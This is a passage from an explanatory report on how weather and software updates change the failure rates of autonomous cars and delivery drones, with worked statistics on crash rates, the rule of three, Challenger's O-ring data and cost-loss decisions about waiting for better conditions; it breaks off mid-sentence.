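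Calibration error covers only the objects that a detector reports. In fog, a detector might report 100 nearby vehicles, each with 90% confidence, get 90 right, and miss another 400 further away. Its calibration error would be zero. A runtime monitor that relied on these confidence scores could not respond to the missed vehicles by stopping the car, because they have no scores.

Vision-language models (VLMs), which answer questions about pictures, can fail in a similar way. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) tested them on driving scenes, then changed the weather in the pictures and repeated the questions. The best models answered 76 to 78% of questions correctly overall. Qwen2.5-VL, one of the more weather-sensitive models, changed its answer for about 34% of the altered pictures, while Moondream, a smaller model, gave much the same answers whatever the weather. An unchanged answer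 can be correct, because fog does not alter the number of lanes. But the researchers found signs that models were guessing from the type of scene. For example, the right answer to a question about using headlights or slowing down at night is usually yes, so a model can score well by answering yes without considering the weather in the picture.

Less is known about how weather affects such a model when it also steers. According to *Lost in Fog* (2026), earlier weather tests had not measured how a degraded image affects the model's reasoning and then the path it plans. A system may also recognize a hazard correctly and still respond unsafely, as when a Waymo car detected floodwater and drove on.

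### Failures in milder conditions

With a physical limit, more of the harmful condition is worse. Learned systems do not always follow this order.

*GSRAIN* (2026) tested a driving system in simulated scenes reconstructed from real driving, with rain of different intensities added. The system had no collisions in clear weather or in rain of 1.2 millimetres an hour. In heavier rain, when a human driver would normally slow down, it generally drove faster than in clear weather, braked and accelerated later, and hit another vehicle. These collision tests covered too few scenes to estimate how common this behaviour is. The study also calculated how many points on the system's planned path would lead to a collision, and how smoothly it drove. Safety and comfort were worst at different rain intensities.

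Sahu and colleagues compared clear days, foggy dusks and stormy nights. The number of routes on which each type of failure occurred was:

| Model and condition | Ran a red light | Hit a fixed object | Left the route's lanes | Became blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAD, clear day | 3 of 34 | 9 of 34 | 8 of 34 | 11 of 34 |
| LEAD, foggy dusk | 0 of 33 | 10 of 33 | 7 of 33 | 13 of 33 |
| LEAD, stormy night | 0 of 33 | 7 of 33 | 6 of 33 | 9 of 33 |
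| SimLingo, clear day | 4 of 34 | 6 of 34 | 6 of 34 | 6 of 34 |
| SimLingo, foggy dusk | 0 of 33 | 4 of 33 | 7 of 33 | 4 of 33 |
| SimLingo, stormy night | 2 of 33 | 16 of 33 | 12 of 33 | 9 of 33 |

SimLingo hit fixed objects on 48% of its stormy routes, four times the share in foggy dusk. One would expect this pattern from a system that relies on cameras. LEAD, however, hit fixed objects and became blocked least often in the storm, and it became blocked most often in foggy dusk. Seven of the nine routes with a red-light violation were in clear daylight, when the signals were easiest to see.

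Most of these differences are small. For LEAD, the difference in blocked routes at dusk comes from four routes and could easily be chance. The three groups also add up to the 100 routes in the test, so each condition apparently had its own routes, and the daytime ones may have had harder junctions. One failure can also prevent another, since a car that gets stuck before a junction can't run the red light there. The red-light result is still a reason to test in good weather, because an operator who looked for faults only in storms would have missed most of the violations in this sample.

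Gaps in the training data are one possible cause of such reversals. A training set may include many sunny days and some storms but hardly any dusks with thin fog. A foggy dusk would then be further from the training examples than a storm, even though it is the milder condition. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

### The Amazon MK30 crashes

A software update can change the conditions in which a machine is safe, even when its hardware stays the same. A clear recent example is Amazon's MK30, a delivery drone with six propellers that can carry about 5 pounds.

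On 16 December 2024, Amazon was testing new software at its range in Pendleton, Oregon. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's account, reports that one MK30 drone dropped a package at a dummy house shortly before 10 a.m. and flew back to its landing pad. At 217 feet above the ground, it cut power to all six propellers, fell and broke up. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same from 183 feet.

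The software on both drones had wrongly registered a landing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed an "incorrect altitude reading from a new software installation," according to a statement quoted in DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025). Shutting down the motors is correct once a drone has landed, but at 217 feet it was certain to destroy the aircraft.

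The drone's predecessor, the MK27, had some protection against this fault. It had a lidar sensor to measure its height and two "squat switches", metal prongs underneath that were pushed in when it touched the ground. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that the MK27 confirmed a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed. Under that rule, a false lidar reading alone could not have confirmed a landing in mid-air. Amazon left the switches off the MK30. A company spokesperson called Bloomberg's reporting misleading, said one could not assume the old system would have prevented the crashes, and said Amazon had found ways to replicate what the switches did.

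Accounts differ on whether rain was involved. Bloomberg reported that the drones were flying in light rain and that, according to NTSB documents, a software update had made their lidar sensors more prone to errors in rain. Amazon had reached a similar conclusion earlier, according to Engadget's *Amazon puts its drone deliveries on hold following two crash incidents*. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* states that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day.

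The NTSB's summary record for the accident, number WPR25LA063, does not resolve the conflict. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the record, which gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update" and does not mention rain. It lists the weather as "VMC", meaning that visibility and distance from cloud were good enough for a pilot to fly by sight, but light rain can fall in such weather. The update is therefore the established cause and rain a disputed trigger. The update either reduced the amount of rain the drone could tolerate or, if there was no rain, made the drone unsafe in weather that should have posed no difficulty.

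The software update did not change the physical limits of the propellers, battery or airframe. A wind limit measured the week before would still have been correct, but the record of safe landings under the old software no longer applied. An operator who dispatches by weather has to know which software version was running when the evidence for each limit was collected.

None of these accounts shows that a learned component caused the crashes. OECD's *Amazon Drone Incident* (2025), an entry in an incident database, attributes them to an "AI malfunction", but that phrase comes from a summary marked as AI-generated. Amazon declined to tell Bloomberg how its altitude-sensing systems work. The fault could have been in an ordinary rule, such as a threshold for deciding which lidar reflections come from the ground.

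Updates to learned components are harder to check than updates to rules. An engineer who changes a threshold can read the changed line and work out which situations it affects. Retraining can alter most of a learned component's parameters, including those behind abilities nobody meant to change, so engineers have to repeat the old tests as well as run new ones.

Amazon paused its drone deliveries in January 2025, but said that the crashes were not the main reason. It cited dust, which could disturb the drones' altitude sensors and had been a more frequent problem in Arizona than in Texas. According to FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved a test plan on 12 March that covered changes to altitude sensing. Amazon reported more than 5,000 test flights over 908 hours before it resumed deliveries. The improved software is another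 example of an update changing a system's limits, this time to the operator's benefit.

### The same weakness in every copy

The two drones in Pendleton failed four minutes apart because they ran the same software. Copies of a learned component also share any gaps left by their training.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a driving system cannot handle a certain kind of flooded street, and an operator has 200 cars in the city. If every car had independently developed software, about two would be expected to fail in such a flood, and more than ten would almost never fail together. If all 200 run the same software, there is a 99% chance that none fails and a 1% chance that all of them do. The expected number of failures is two in both cases, but the shared software can strand all 200 cars within an hour, and the operator may go through many storms without seeing any sign of the problem.

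Machines of the same model also share physical limits. Drones of one model, for example, have about the same top airspeed, so a strong enough wind stops them all. The operator knows that speed in advance and can ground the whole fleet when the forecast wind exceeds it. But the operator usually discovers an unknown weakness in a learned system when the first machine fails, and other machines may already be on their way to the same place.

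Two Amazon MK30 drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025. According to records on NTSB Reports (2025), a website that republishes accident records, the first drone's data ended at 9:49 a.m., about 150 feet west of the crane and 200 feet above the ground. The second drone's data ended nine minutes later, about 160 feet east of the crane. FLYING reported that the crane's operator was still investigating the first impact when the second drone struck. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, argued that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes pointed to a "systemic problem". These accounts do not establish why the drones failed to avoid the crane, or whether learned software was at fault.

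A larger fleet encounters rare faults sooner. Amazon's drones now make nearly 6,000 flights a day, according to a company statement in Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. Suppose an update causes a crash once in 10,000 flights. A test programme of 5,000 flights would have a 61% chance of no such crash. If every drone then received the update, the fleet would have about four such crashes a week. Releasing the update to a few drones first would limit the damage, provided those drones flew in the conditions where the fault appears.

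Once engineers understand a fault in the drones' shared software, they can quickly correct it on every drone with one update, whereas they have to replace a weak motor mount on each aircraft.

### Uncertainty in physical limits

Physical limits are less exact in practice than in an equation. For the drone, this is mainly because the actual wind can differ greatly from the forecast. Forecasts usually give the average wind speed at 10 metres above the ground. Over open country, wind speed rises roughly with the seventh root of height, so at 100 metres it is about 1.4 times as high. If gusts are 50% stronger than the average, a forecast of 8 metres per second means gusts of almost 17 at 100 metres, which is more than the top airspeed of a drone limited to 15.

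Wave limits have a similar complication. Sea forecasts give the significant wave height, H, which is the average height of the highest third of the waves. Individual waves are often higher. In a steady sea, the largest of N waves is typically about:

largest wave = H × √(ln N / 2)

For 1,000 waves, which take a little over two hours to pass at one every eight seconds, this gives 1.86 times H. A vessel that can safely take single waves of 2 metres should therefore not go out when the forecast H is 2 metres, because it would probably meet a wave of about 3.7 metres.

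Limits also change as equipment ages. A drone that can fly for 30 minutes on a new battery can fly for only 24 once the battery has lost a fifth of its capacity, and a worn propeller needs more power for the same lift. Designers may also not know a new machine's limits well at first. Amazon's first delivery drones were vulnerable even to modest gusts, as Claims Journal notes, and the company went through dozens of designs to make them tougher. Poor knowledge of a physical limit can be fatal, as it was in 1986, when cold stiffened the booster seals on the space shuttle Challenger.

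For systems with fixed physical limits, engineers usually know which quantity to measure and whether higher or lower values are worse. They can record gusts, test an old battery or test a seal in the cold, and then widen the safety margin. For a learned component, they may not know whether failures depend on the rain rate, the drops on the lens, the colour of a coat or some combination.

### Retraining

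A learned component's limits can also improve in ways that a physical limit cannot. Adding pictures of fog to the training data may teach a detector to recognise the faint outline of a car. *ObsDriveBench* (2026) tested this with models that answer questions about driving scenes from camera, lidar and radar data. Existing models did worse in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. A model trained on normal weather and then given reinforcement learning on bad weather improved in all three of the abilities tested: judging how much of a scene was observable, locating objects, and choosing a response to a risk. The test used multiple-choice questions, and a model that answers them correctly may still steer badly.

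Such experiments help separate the two kinds of limit. If retraining with the same sensors restores some of the lost performance, the training was responsible for that part of the loss. Some of the remaining loss may be physical. If fog leaves a lidar's returning signal too weak for the sensor to register, training cannot recover it, and the operator needs another sensor, a lower speed or better weather. Sahu and colleagues suggest that driving models may need lidar and radar as well as cameras in bad weather, because collisions with fixed objects on stormy nights rose sharply for SimLingo but not for LEAD. The two models differ in more than their sensors, so this comparison alone cannot prove that the sensors made the difference.

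Physical limits can also change. NASA's engineers sped up the Ingenuity helicopter's rotors, but they could calculate the extra lift before trying it. A team that adds foggy pictures to a training set has to test the new version to find out how much fog it can handle and whether it has become worse at anything else.

*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes such a check on a real car. The project included more than 740 test runs in simulation, on the car's hardware and on the road. The researchers fine-tuned a driving model, or trained it further on additional data, and drove it in normal conditions to check that it had not become worse there. They then compared the old and new versions with mud on the windscreen, raindrops, glare, wet roads and heavy cloud, with three runs in each condition. Three runs can expose a frequent failure, but a car that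 fails on one run in five would still pass all three about half the time.

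## Measuring how failure rates change with conditions

Crashes on public roads are much rarer than one test run in five, so measuring their rate takes far more driving. Calculating the failure rate in a particular condition also requires knowing how much the vehicles drove in that condition, which most published crash records leave out.

### Crashes without miles

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compares several kinds of driving in San Francisco, including automated test cars with a safety driver on board. These test cars had 145 crashes between December 2019 and November 2022, of which 133 (91.7%) happened in clear weather, seven under cloud, four in rain and one in fog. San Francisco is mostly dry, so a high share of crashes would be expected in clear weather even if rain made crashes more likely. Chen and Shladover point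 out that they had no data on how many miles the cars drove in each kind of weather, so the counts can't be used to calculate a crash rate for rain.

The cars drove about 9.2 million miles in total. The rate in rain depends on how many of those miles were rainy:

| Assumed share of miles in rain | Crashes per million miles in rain | Crashes per million miles in other weather |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43 | 15 |
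| 2.8% | 16 | 16 |
| 10% | 4 | 17 |

The same four crashes could therefore mean that rain nearly tripled the crash rate or cut it by three quarters. Four is also a very small count, consistent with any true average between about 1 and 10, so the possible rates would still span a ninefold range even if the rain mileage were known exactly.

The crash reports also leave out crashes that safety drivers prevented by taking over in time. If drivers took over more often in wet weather, the four crashes in the rain understate how often the software would have crashed by itself.

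California's reports include crashes that happened while a person was driving. In *Divergent Effects of Factors on Crashes under Autonomous and Conventional Driving Modes*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2021) sorted 180 San Francisco crashes of automated cars into 96 in autonomous mode and 84 in manual mode. Three crashes in each group happened in rain. Thirty-six of the autonomous-mode crashes happened at night, compared with 15 of the manual ones, but companies may have run the software more at night.

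### The rule of three

An operator with good exposure records may have no failures to count. Suppose a fleet drives n miles in heavy rain without a failure. If the true failure rate is λ per mile, the chance of such a record is exp(−λn), by the formula that gives the chance of completing a mission. Setting this chance to 5% gives:

exp(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = ln(20) ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/n

A system with a failure rate above 3/n would have less than a 5% chance of completing n trials without a failure. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and this shortcut is known as the rule of three.

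To show that it fails less than once per million rainy miles, a fleet has to drive 3 million rainy miles without a failure. If 5% of its miles are rainy, it has to drive 60 million miles in all. Heavy rain at night might account for 1% of miles, which would raise the total to 300 million.

A single failure lengthens the test. The rainy mileage needed to support the same claim is:

| Failures seen in rain | Rainy miles needed | Total miles, if 5% are rainy |
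|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 60 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 95 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 126 million |
| 3 | 7.8 million | 155 million |

A good system can easily miss the clean record. If the true rate is half a failure per million miles, the chance of driving 3 million miles without one is exp(−1.5), or 22%. An engineer who wants a fair chance of passing such a system has to plan a longer test. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a standard formula for its length:

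n ≥ (z₁√(p(1−p)) + z₂√(p₀(1−p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²

Here p₀ is the highest acceptable failure rate and p is the rate the engineer expects. The numbers z₁ and z₂ come from the normal distribution and set the risks of rejecting a good system and accepting a bad one. If each mile counts as one test, p₀ is one failure per million miles, and p is half that, then a 20% risk of rejecting the good system (z₁ = 0.84) and a 5% risk of accepting the bad one (z₂ = 1.64) give an n of about 20 million rainy miles, or 400 million miles in all weathers. The system could then have about a dozen failures and still pass.

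These figures hold only if the failure rate stays constant during the test. A software update can change it, as the Amazon drone crashes showed, and a fleet that updates its software every month may never collect 3 million rainy miles on one version.

The calculation also treats each mile as a separate trial, but cars out in the same storm face the same flooded streets. Suppose a fleet collects its 3 million rainy miles in 20 storms, and one storm in 30 brings flooding its software can't handle. There is a 51% chance that none of the 20 storms brings such flooding. Twenty storms without a failure show only that fewer than about 14% of storms cause the software to fail, however many cars were out.

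Operators with only a few missions, such as those who send underwater vehicles beneath ice, sometimes use experts' estimates instead of a measured failure rate.

### When the mix of conditions changes

A fleet's average failure rate can fall while its rate in every condition rises. Suppose the invented fleet from the start gets 20% worse in both dry weather and heavy rain from one year to the next. In the second year, its operator also cancels more of the rainy trips:

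| Year | Share of miles in heavy rain | Failures per million dry miles | Failures per million rainy miles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.0 | 20 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 2% | 1.2 | 24 | 1.66 |

The average improves by 15% because the fleet does less of its driving in the rain, where it fails most. Passengers are safer, but only because the operator cancelled those trips. The cars themselves have become worse, and a manager who credits the software with the improvement might send them back out in the rain. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

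Comparing both years on the same mix of conditions corrects this. Applying the second year's rates to the first year's mix, which had 5% rain, gives an average of 0.95 × 1.2 + 0.05 × 24 = 2.34, 20% higher than in the first year. This adjustment, called standardisation, needs a separate failure rate for each condition, and calculating those rates requires the exposure in each.

Test results depend on the mix of test cases in the same way. Wiesbrock describes a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Weighting the results by the numbers of cats and dogs in Germany gives 90.7%. For the same reason, a pedestrian detector tested mostly on sunny pictures would look better than it is.

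### Matching automated crashes with human ones

If nobody knows how many miles the vehicles drove, an analyst can compare crashes with other crashes. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, collected 2,100 crashes of vehicles with some automation and 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. Their best-known result is an odds ratio of 5.25 for dawn and dusk.

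Of the 2,100 crashes, 1,099 involved vehicles with an automated driving system and 1,001 involved vehicles with only driver assistance, which leaves a person responsible for the driving. Abdel-Aty and Ding left the driver-assistance crashes out of the matched analysis, so the 5.25 figure comes from 548 crashes of automated vehicles in California.

One study matched each automated crash with five human crashes on the same weekday, at the same time of day, and in the same place or a similar one within five miles. Matching prevents some false conclusions, such as that a fleet has a special problem with busy streets and Friday nights when it mainly works in those conditions. The study then used a statistical model to find conditions that were more common in the automated crashes than in their matched human ones.

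An odds ratio of 5.25 does not mean that automated cars crash 5.25 times as often at dusk as human drivers do. For a simple comparison of counts, it is:

odds ratio = (automated crashes at dusk ÷ automated crashes at other times) ÷ (human crashes at dusk ÷ human crashes at other times)

Each count is a crash rate multiplied by the miles driven, so the ratio rises if dusk is especially dangerous for automated cars or if they do more of their driving then. If people drive 5% of their miles at dawn or dusk, automated cars would produce a ratio of 5.25 by driving about 22% of theirs then, even with no extra danger. Matching by time of day should remove much of this effect but not all of it, because the hour of dusk changes with the seasons and the matching variables don't include season. At 6:30 p.m. in San Francisco, it is dark in December, dusk in mid-October and daylight in July.

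In the unmatched data, though, only 3.5% of the 2,100 automated-vehicle crashes happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.9% of the human-driven ones. If the 548 matched automated-vehicle crashes had a similar share, about 19 of them happened in that light, which helps explain why the 95% confidence interval is so wide (2.55 to 10.79). Abdel-Aty and Ding report that a different model, fitted to the full data, also linked automated crashes with dawn and dusk. But both models adjust for the type of crash, which may depend on the light, so their agreement is weaker support than two independent datasets would give.

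A person was driving in 72% of the 67 crashes where an automated vehicle hit another vehicle from behind. Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that cameras and other sensors adapt poorly to changing light, which is plausible, but they did not test that explanation. Their result is a good reason to measure exposure at dusk, but it is too weak to justify an operating limit.

For rain, the matched odds ratio was 0.335, interpreted in the paper as a lower likelihood of a crash for automated cars than for human-driven ones. The low ratio could equally come from automated fleets staying in the depot when it rains, since crashes matched by weekday, hour and street can still happen in different weather. The unmatched data again show the opposite, with rain present in 11% of the 2,100 crashes involving automated or driver-assistance cars and 5% of those involving human-driven cars. Most of that difference probably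 comes from the driver-assistance cars, which had a much higher share of crashes in rain than the automated ones.

### Crash types and crash rates

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) needs no mileage data because it compares only the share of crashes that belongs to each type. Jang used a language model to sort operators' reports to the US road-safety regulator into the crash types used in a national sample of police reports. The comparison covered 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024, of which up to 576 were driverless. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers, depending on which crashes counted as serious enough for a police report. For single-vehicle crashes, the share was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large.

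A share can rise while the corresponding rate falls. Suppose a fleet has 100 crashes, ten of them at dusk. Better software then reduces the total to 40 over the same miles, with eight at dusk. The share at dusk doubles from 10% to 20%, although the fleet has fewer crashes at dusk. Jang states that the method can't show whether automated cars crash more or less often than people.

Jang also uses quasi-induced exposure, a technique that substitutes crash counts for mileage. In a rear-end crash, the vehicle in front is often there by chance, so the number of times a fleet's cars are hit from behind roughly measures how much they drive. Driverless cars ran into the back of another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind, while for human-driven vehicles the two numbers are equal. The method fails if automated cars are hit from behind more often because they brake abruptly,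 but Jang found no sign of this in how the cars were moving when struck.

An analyst could calculate this ratio separately for wet and dry roads, but the comparison would be distorted because rain also makes the drivers behind more likely to skid. Jang did not make this comparison, and the form that the language model filled in for each crash had a field for lighting but none for weather.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, calculated crash rates. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the narratives of 977 incidents and excluded those that happened on private land, happened under manual control or were not really crashes. For the remaining 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, because the rules make operators report scrapes that human drivers rarely mention. Only Waymo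 published its mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* gives 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 that Smart Cities Dive gives for human drivers.

The overall rates are total crashes divided by total miles, so they depend on how much Waymo and human drivers each drove in each city. Collision Repair Mag reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin result is based on about 555,000 miles, over which human drivers would average about two crashes, so one crash more or less would change Waymo's rate there by roughly half.

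Waymo's cars may have avoided storms that human drivers went through, but this could explain only a small part of the 68%. In Abdel-Aty and Ding's California data, 5% of human crashes happened in rain, so removing every rainy mile and crash from the human record would lower the human crash rate by less than 5%. IIHS's result is good evidence that these cars crashed less often than people in the conditions they drove in. It doesn't include a rate for rain, and if 5% of Waymo's 64 crashes happened in rain, there would be only about three to study.

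*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a study by Waymo's own researchers, covers more miles (56.7 million, all driverless) but sorts the crashes differently, into eleven types such as collisions at intersections.

None of these studies shows how much rain, fog or snow raises the failure rate of an automated car. The operators probably have most of the data needed to estimate this for rain, because they know where each car was at every minute and could match those records with rainfall measurements. The matching would be imprecise, since rain can vary a lot across even a small site. But an estimate with known errors would be more useful than the present range of estimates, from a quarter of the normal crash rate to nearly three times the normal rate.

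### Challenger and the coldest launch

Measuring a failure rate is even harder if the system has never operated in the condition. The best-known example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart less than two minutes after launch on 28 January 1986, killing everyone on board. The rubber O-rings that sealed the joints in its booster rockets did not seal properly in the cold, and hot gas leaked through one of the joints, causing the breakup.

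The forecast for that morning was 31°F, just below freezing. A University of Waterloo teaching page describes a three-hour teleconference the evening before, in which engineers and managers discussed the cold. They looked at a plot of O-ring damage against temperature that included only the flights with damage. Damage had occurred on both warm and cold days, so the plot showed no clear trend.

Without the undamaged flights, the failure rate can't be calculated, just as a crash rate can't be calculated without the miles driven. With those flights included, the pattern is much clearer. Every launch at 65°F or below had damaged rings, while none at 76°F or above did.

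Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley analysed the full record in 1989. They had data from 23 earlier flights, each with six main O-rings, as a Stanford University course note explains. The boosters of one further flight were lost at sea. The three statisticians fitted a logistic curve, which relates the chance p that a ring suffers damage to the temperature T:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bT)))

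The curve keeps p between 0 and 1 at every temperature, and a negative b makes damage more likely in the cold. Combining p with an estimate of how likely damage was to lead to catastrophic failure of a joint gave a chance of catastrophic failure of at least 13% at 31°F and at least 2% at 60°F. Waiting for a 60°F day would therefore have removed most of the estimated risk.

The 24 earlier flights had all avoided catastrophe, but this was weak evidence of safety even in mild weather. By the rule of three, 24 successes are compatible with a failure chance of up to about 12% per flight. None of those flights had launched below freezing, so they set no upper bound on the chance of failure in those conditions.

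The earlier launches had taken place between 53°F and 81°F, a range of 28 degrees. The new launch, at 31°F, was 22 degrees colder than any of them. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data*, therefore call a prediction for that temperature an "enormous extrapolation".

A small error in the curve's slope, b, has a larger effect farther from the data. At 53°F, which is 14 degrees below the middle of the recorded range (67°F), an error in b shifts the value inside the exponential by 14 times that error. At 31°F, 36 degrees below the middle, the shift is 36 times the error.

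The shape of the curve is also a guess outside the recorded range. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ring has a 5% chance of damage at 75°F and a 25% chance at 55°F. A straight line and a logistic curve can both pass through these two points:

| Temperature | Straight line | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 75°F | 5% | 5% |
| 65°F | 15% | 12% |
| 55°F | 25% | 25% |
| 31°F | 49% | 75% |

Distinguishing a rate of 12% from one of 15% at 65°F would take more than a thousand rings, and the 23 flights had only 138. So the data can't show which curve is right, yet the curves' predictions for 31°F are far apart. Rubber might also stop sealing altogether below some temperature, in which case both curves would predict too few failures.

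To resolve this, engineers needed to test the joint in the cold or know enough about the rubber to justify a particular curve. More launches at 70°F would not have helped. Without such tests or knowledge, the 13% is better treated as a warning than as a measurement. The uncertainty mattered less for the launch decision, because nothing in the record suggested that the joint was safer at 31°F than at 53°F.

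### Simulation and models of the conditions

Simulation can supply miles in conditions that are rare or dangerous on real roads, but engineers still have to decide which conditions to simulate and how often. Wiesbrock proposes describing the ODD as a set of probabilities. The first step is to list the things that can occur, such as kinds of track, signals, weather and people, and to divide their properties into classes, such as weak, moderate and strong wind. Each combination of classes is an abstract test case with a probability of occurring, and testers draw cases at random according to these probabilities.

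Many conditions occur together, so multiplying their separate probabilities gives wrong answers. Wiesbrock represents the links with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each condition to the conditions whose probabilities it affects. In a simple network, the season affects both rain and darkness:

P(season, rain, dark) = P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(dark | season)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose a fleet drives half its miles in the winter half of the year. In winter 8% of its miles are rainy and 50% are dark, and in summer 2% are rainy and 20% are dark. Over the year, 5% of miles are rainy and 35% are dark, and multiplying the two gives 1.75% for miles that are both rainy and dark. The network gives 0.5 × 8% × 50% + 0.5 × 2% × 20% = 2.2%, about a quarter more, because rain and long nights both come in winter.

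A full network needs a table of probabilities for every combination of linked conditions, and the tables become unmanageable for a real railway or city. With Wiesbrock's method, the engineer provides only the overall frequency of each condition and a simple description of how one affects another, such as colder weather in winter, and an algorithm calculates the remaining probabilities.

The model can also correct a test set that has the wrong mix of conditions, by giving more weight to results from the conditions that the testers underrepresented. This is the standardisation used for the two-year fleet comparison. Weighting can't make up for a missing condition, so a test set with no tests in snow can't provide a failure rate for snow.

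Testing conditions in the proportions in which they occur works well for estimating the overall failure rate but gives little information about rare conditions. If dense fog makes up 0.1% of driving, a random set of 10,000 tests contains about ten in fog. A system that fails in fog a quarter of the time could still pass all ten. Another 3,000 tests in fog, with no failures, would reduce the upper bound on the failure rate in fog to 0.1%. Engineers could then weight that result by the true share of fog when estimating the overall rate.

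A fleet can also meet its overall failure limit and still be dangerous in one condition. For example, a fleet might fail 0.4 times per million miles in ordinary weather and 500 times per million in fog. If fog makes up 0.1% of its miles, it averages 0.9 failures per million miles, which meets a limit of one. Wiesbrock makes the same point about a detector that meets its overall target but misses people with dark skin 200 times as often as people with light skin, and argues that such a requirement has to hold for each group separately. For the same reason, an operator deciding when to run a fleet needs a separate limit for each kind of weather.

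The method requires a complete list of conditions, because a hazard that nobody listed never appears in a test. The probabilities also have to match the place where the system will run. Wiesbrock assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within each class and advises dividing classes further until it is, but admits that this is hardly possible to do systematically. For example, if the class "heavy rain" includes both clean and wet camera lenses, its measured failure rate depends on how often each occurred in the tests. Wiesbrock demonstrates the modelling for automatic trains, but does not compare its predictions with failures in service.

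Simulated tests also require a realistic simulator. Several of the simulated-weather studies left radar unchanged in fog, and a simulator with that assumption can't reveal radar failures caused by fog. Running more tests reduces random error but doesn't correct the simulator. If real cars fail 12 times per million rainy miles and simulated cars fail 4 times, simulating another billion miles will only give a more precise estimate of the simulated rate.

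## Deciding whether to start now or wait

To decide whether a trip should go ahead tonight, the operator has to consider the chance of rain, the consequences of a failure and the consequences of waiting, as well as the failure rate in rain. Meteorologists developed the basic calculation for people who have to act on uncertain forecasts.

### The cost-loss model

Suppose a fruit grower can protect a crop from frost for $500, and an unprotected crop would lose $10,000 in a frost. Protection costs $500 whatever the weather does. Doing nothing costs $10,000 times the chance of frost, on average. If C is the cost of protection, L the loss and p the forecast probability, the grower should protect when pL is greater than C, or:

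p > C/L

Here C/L is 0.05, so the grower should protect the crop whenever the chance of frost is above 5%.

*GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learned weather model, credits this cost-loss model to work by Thompson in 1952 and Allan Murphy in 1977. It gives typical ratios for severe weather of about 0.01 to 0.2 and cites *Economic Value of Weather and Climate Forecasts*, which Murphy edited with Richard Katz, for examples. With ratios that low, people should often take precautions against events that probably won't happen. Two people with the same forecast can also be right to act differently. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) explains that at a 10% chance of rain, only users with a ratio below 10% should take precautions.

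The model assumes that bad weather always causes the loss and that protection always prevents it. Neither is true of an autonomous vehicle, which completes most of its trips in bad weather and fails on a few in good weather.

### Adding the chance of failure

Let q_b be the chance that a trip fails in bad conditions and q_g the chance that it fails in good ones. If the operator can pay C to wait for conditions that are sure to be good, the expected costs are:

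cost of going now = [p × q_b + (1 − p) × q_g] × L

cost of waiting = C + q_g × L

The operator runs the good-weather risk either way, so it cancels out. Waiting is cheaper when:

p (q_b − q_g) L > C

Suppose that waiting for good conditions costs $2,000, a failure costs $1,000,000, and the chance of failure is 0.02 in bad conditions and 0.001 in good ones. Bad conditions then add 0.019 × $1,000,000, or $19,000, to the expected loss. The operator should wait if the chance of bad conditions is above $2,000 / $19,000, or about 10.5%. A 5% chance therefore favors going, and a 20% chance favors waiting.

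The threshold depends heavily on q_b:

| Chance of failure in bad conditions | Extra expected loss | Wait if the chance of bad conditions exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | $1,000 | Never wait |
| 0.005 | $4,000 | 50% |
| 0.02 | $19,000 | 10.5% |
| 0.05 | $49,000 | 4.1% |

The uncertainty in published crash data about how rain affects automated cars is at least as large as the difference between neighbouring rows. An operator with an accurate forecast but a poor estimate of q_b may therefore not know whether to wait.

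For a driverless-truck company such as Aurora, C is mostly the cost of idle trucks. L can be far larger than the damage from one crash. Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes were enough to shut down whole programmes. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, and a Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

Some of the loss falls on people who have no say in the decision. If the operator in the example pays only 40% of the cost of a failure and strangers bear the rest, its threshold for waiting rises from 10.5% to 26%. A company that minimises its own costs would then start on a 20% forecast, even though waiting has the lower expected cost overall.

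### Waiting more than once

Good weather may not arrive after a single wait. Suppose today is bad and each later day is good with chance g, independently of the days before. An operator who holds out for the first good day waits 1/g days on average and pays C/g. Waiting still saves (q_b − q_g)L, so it is worthwhile when:

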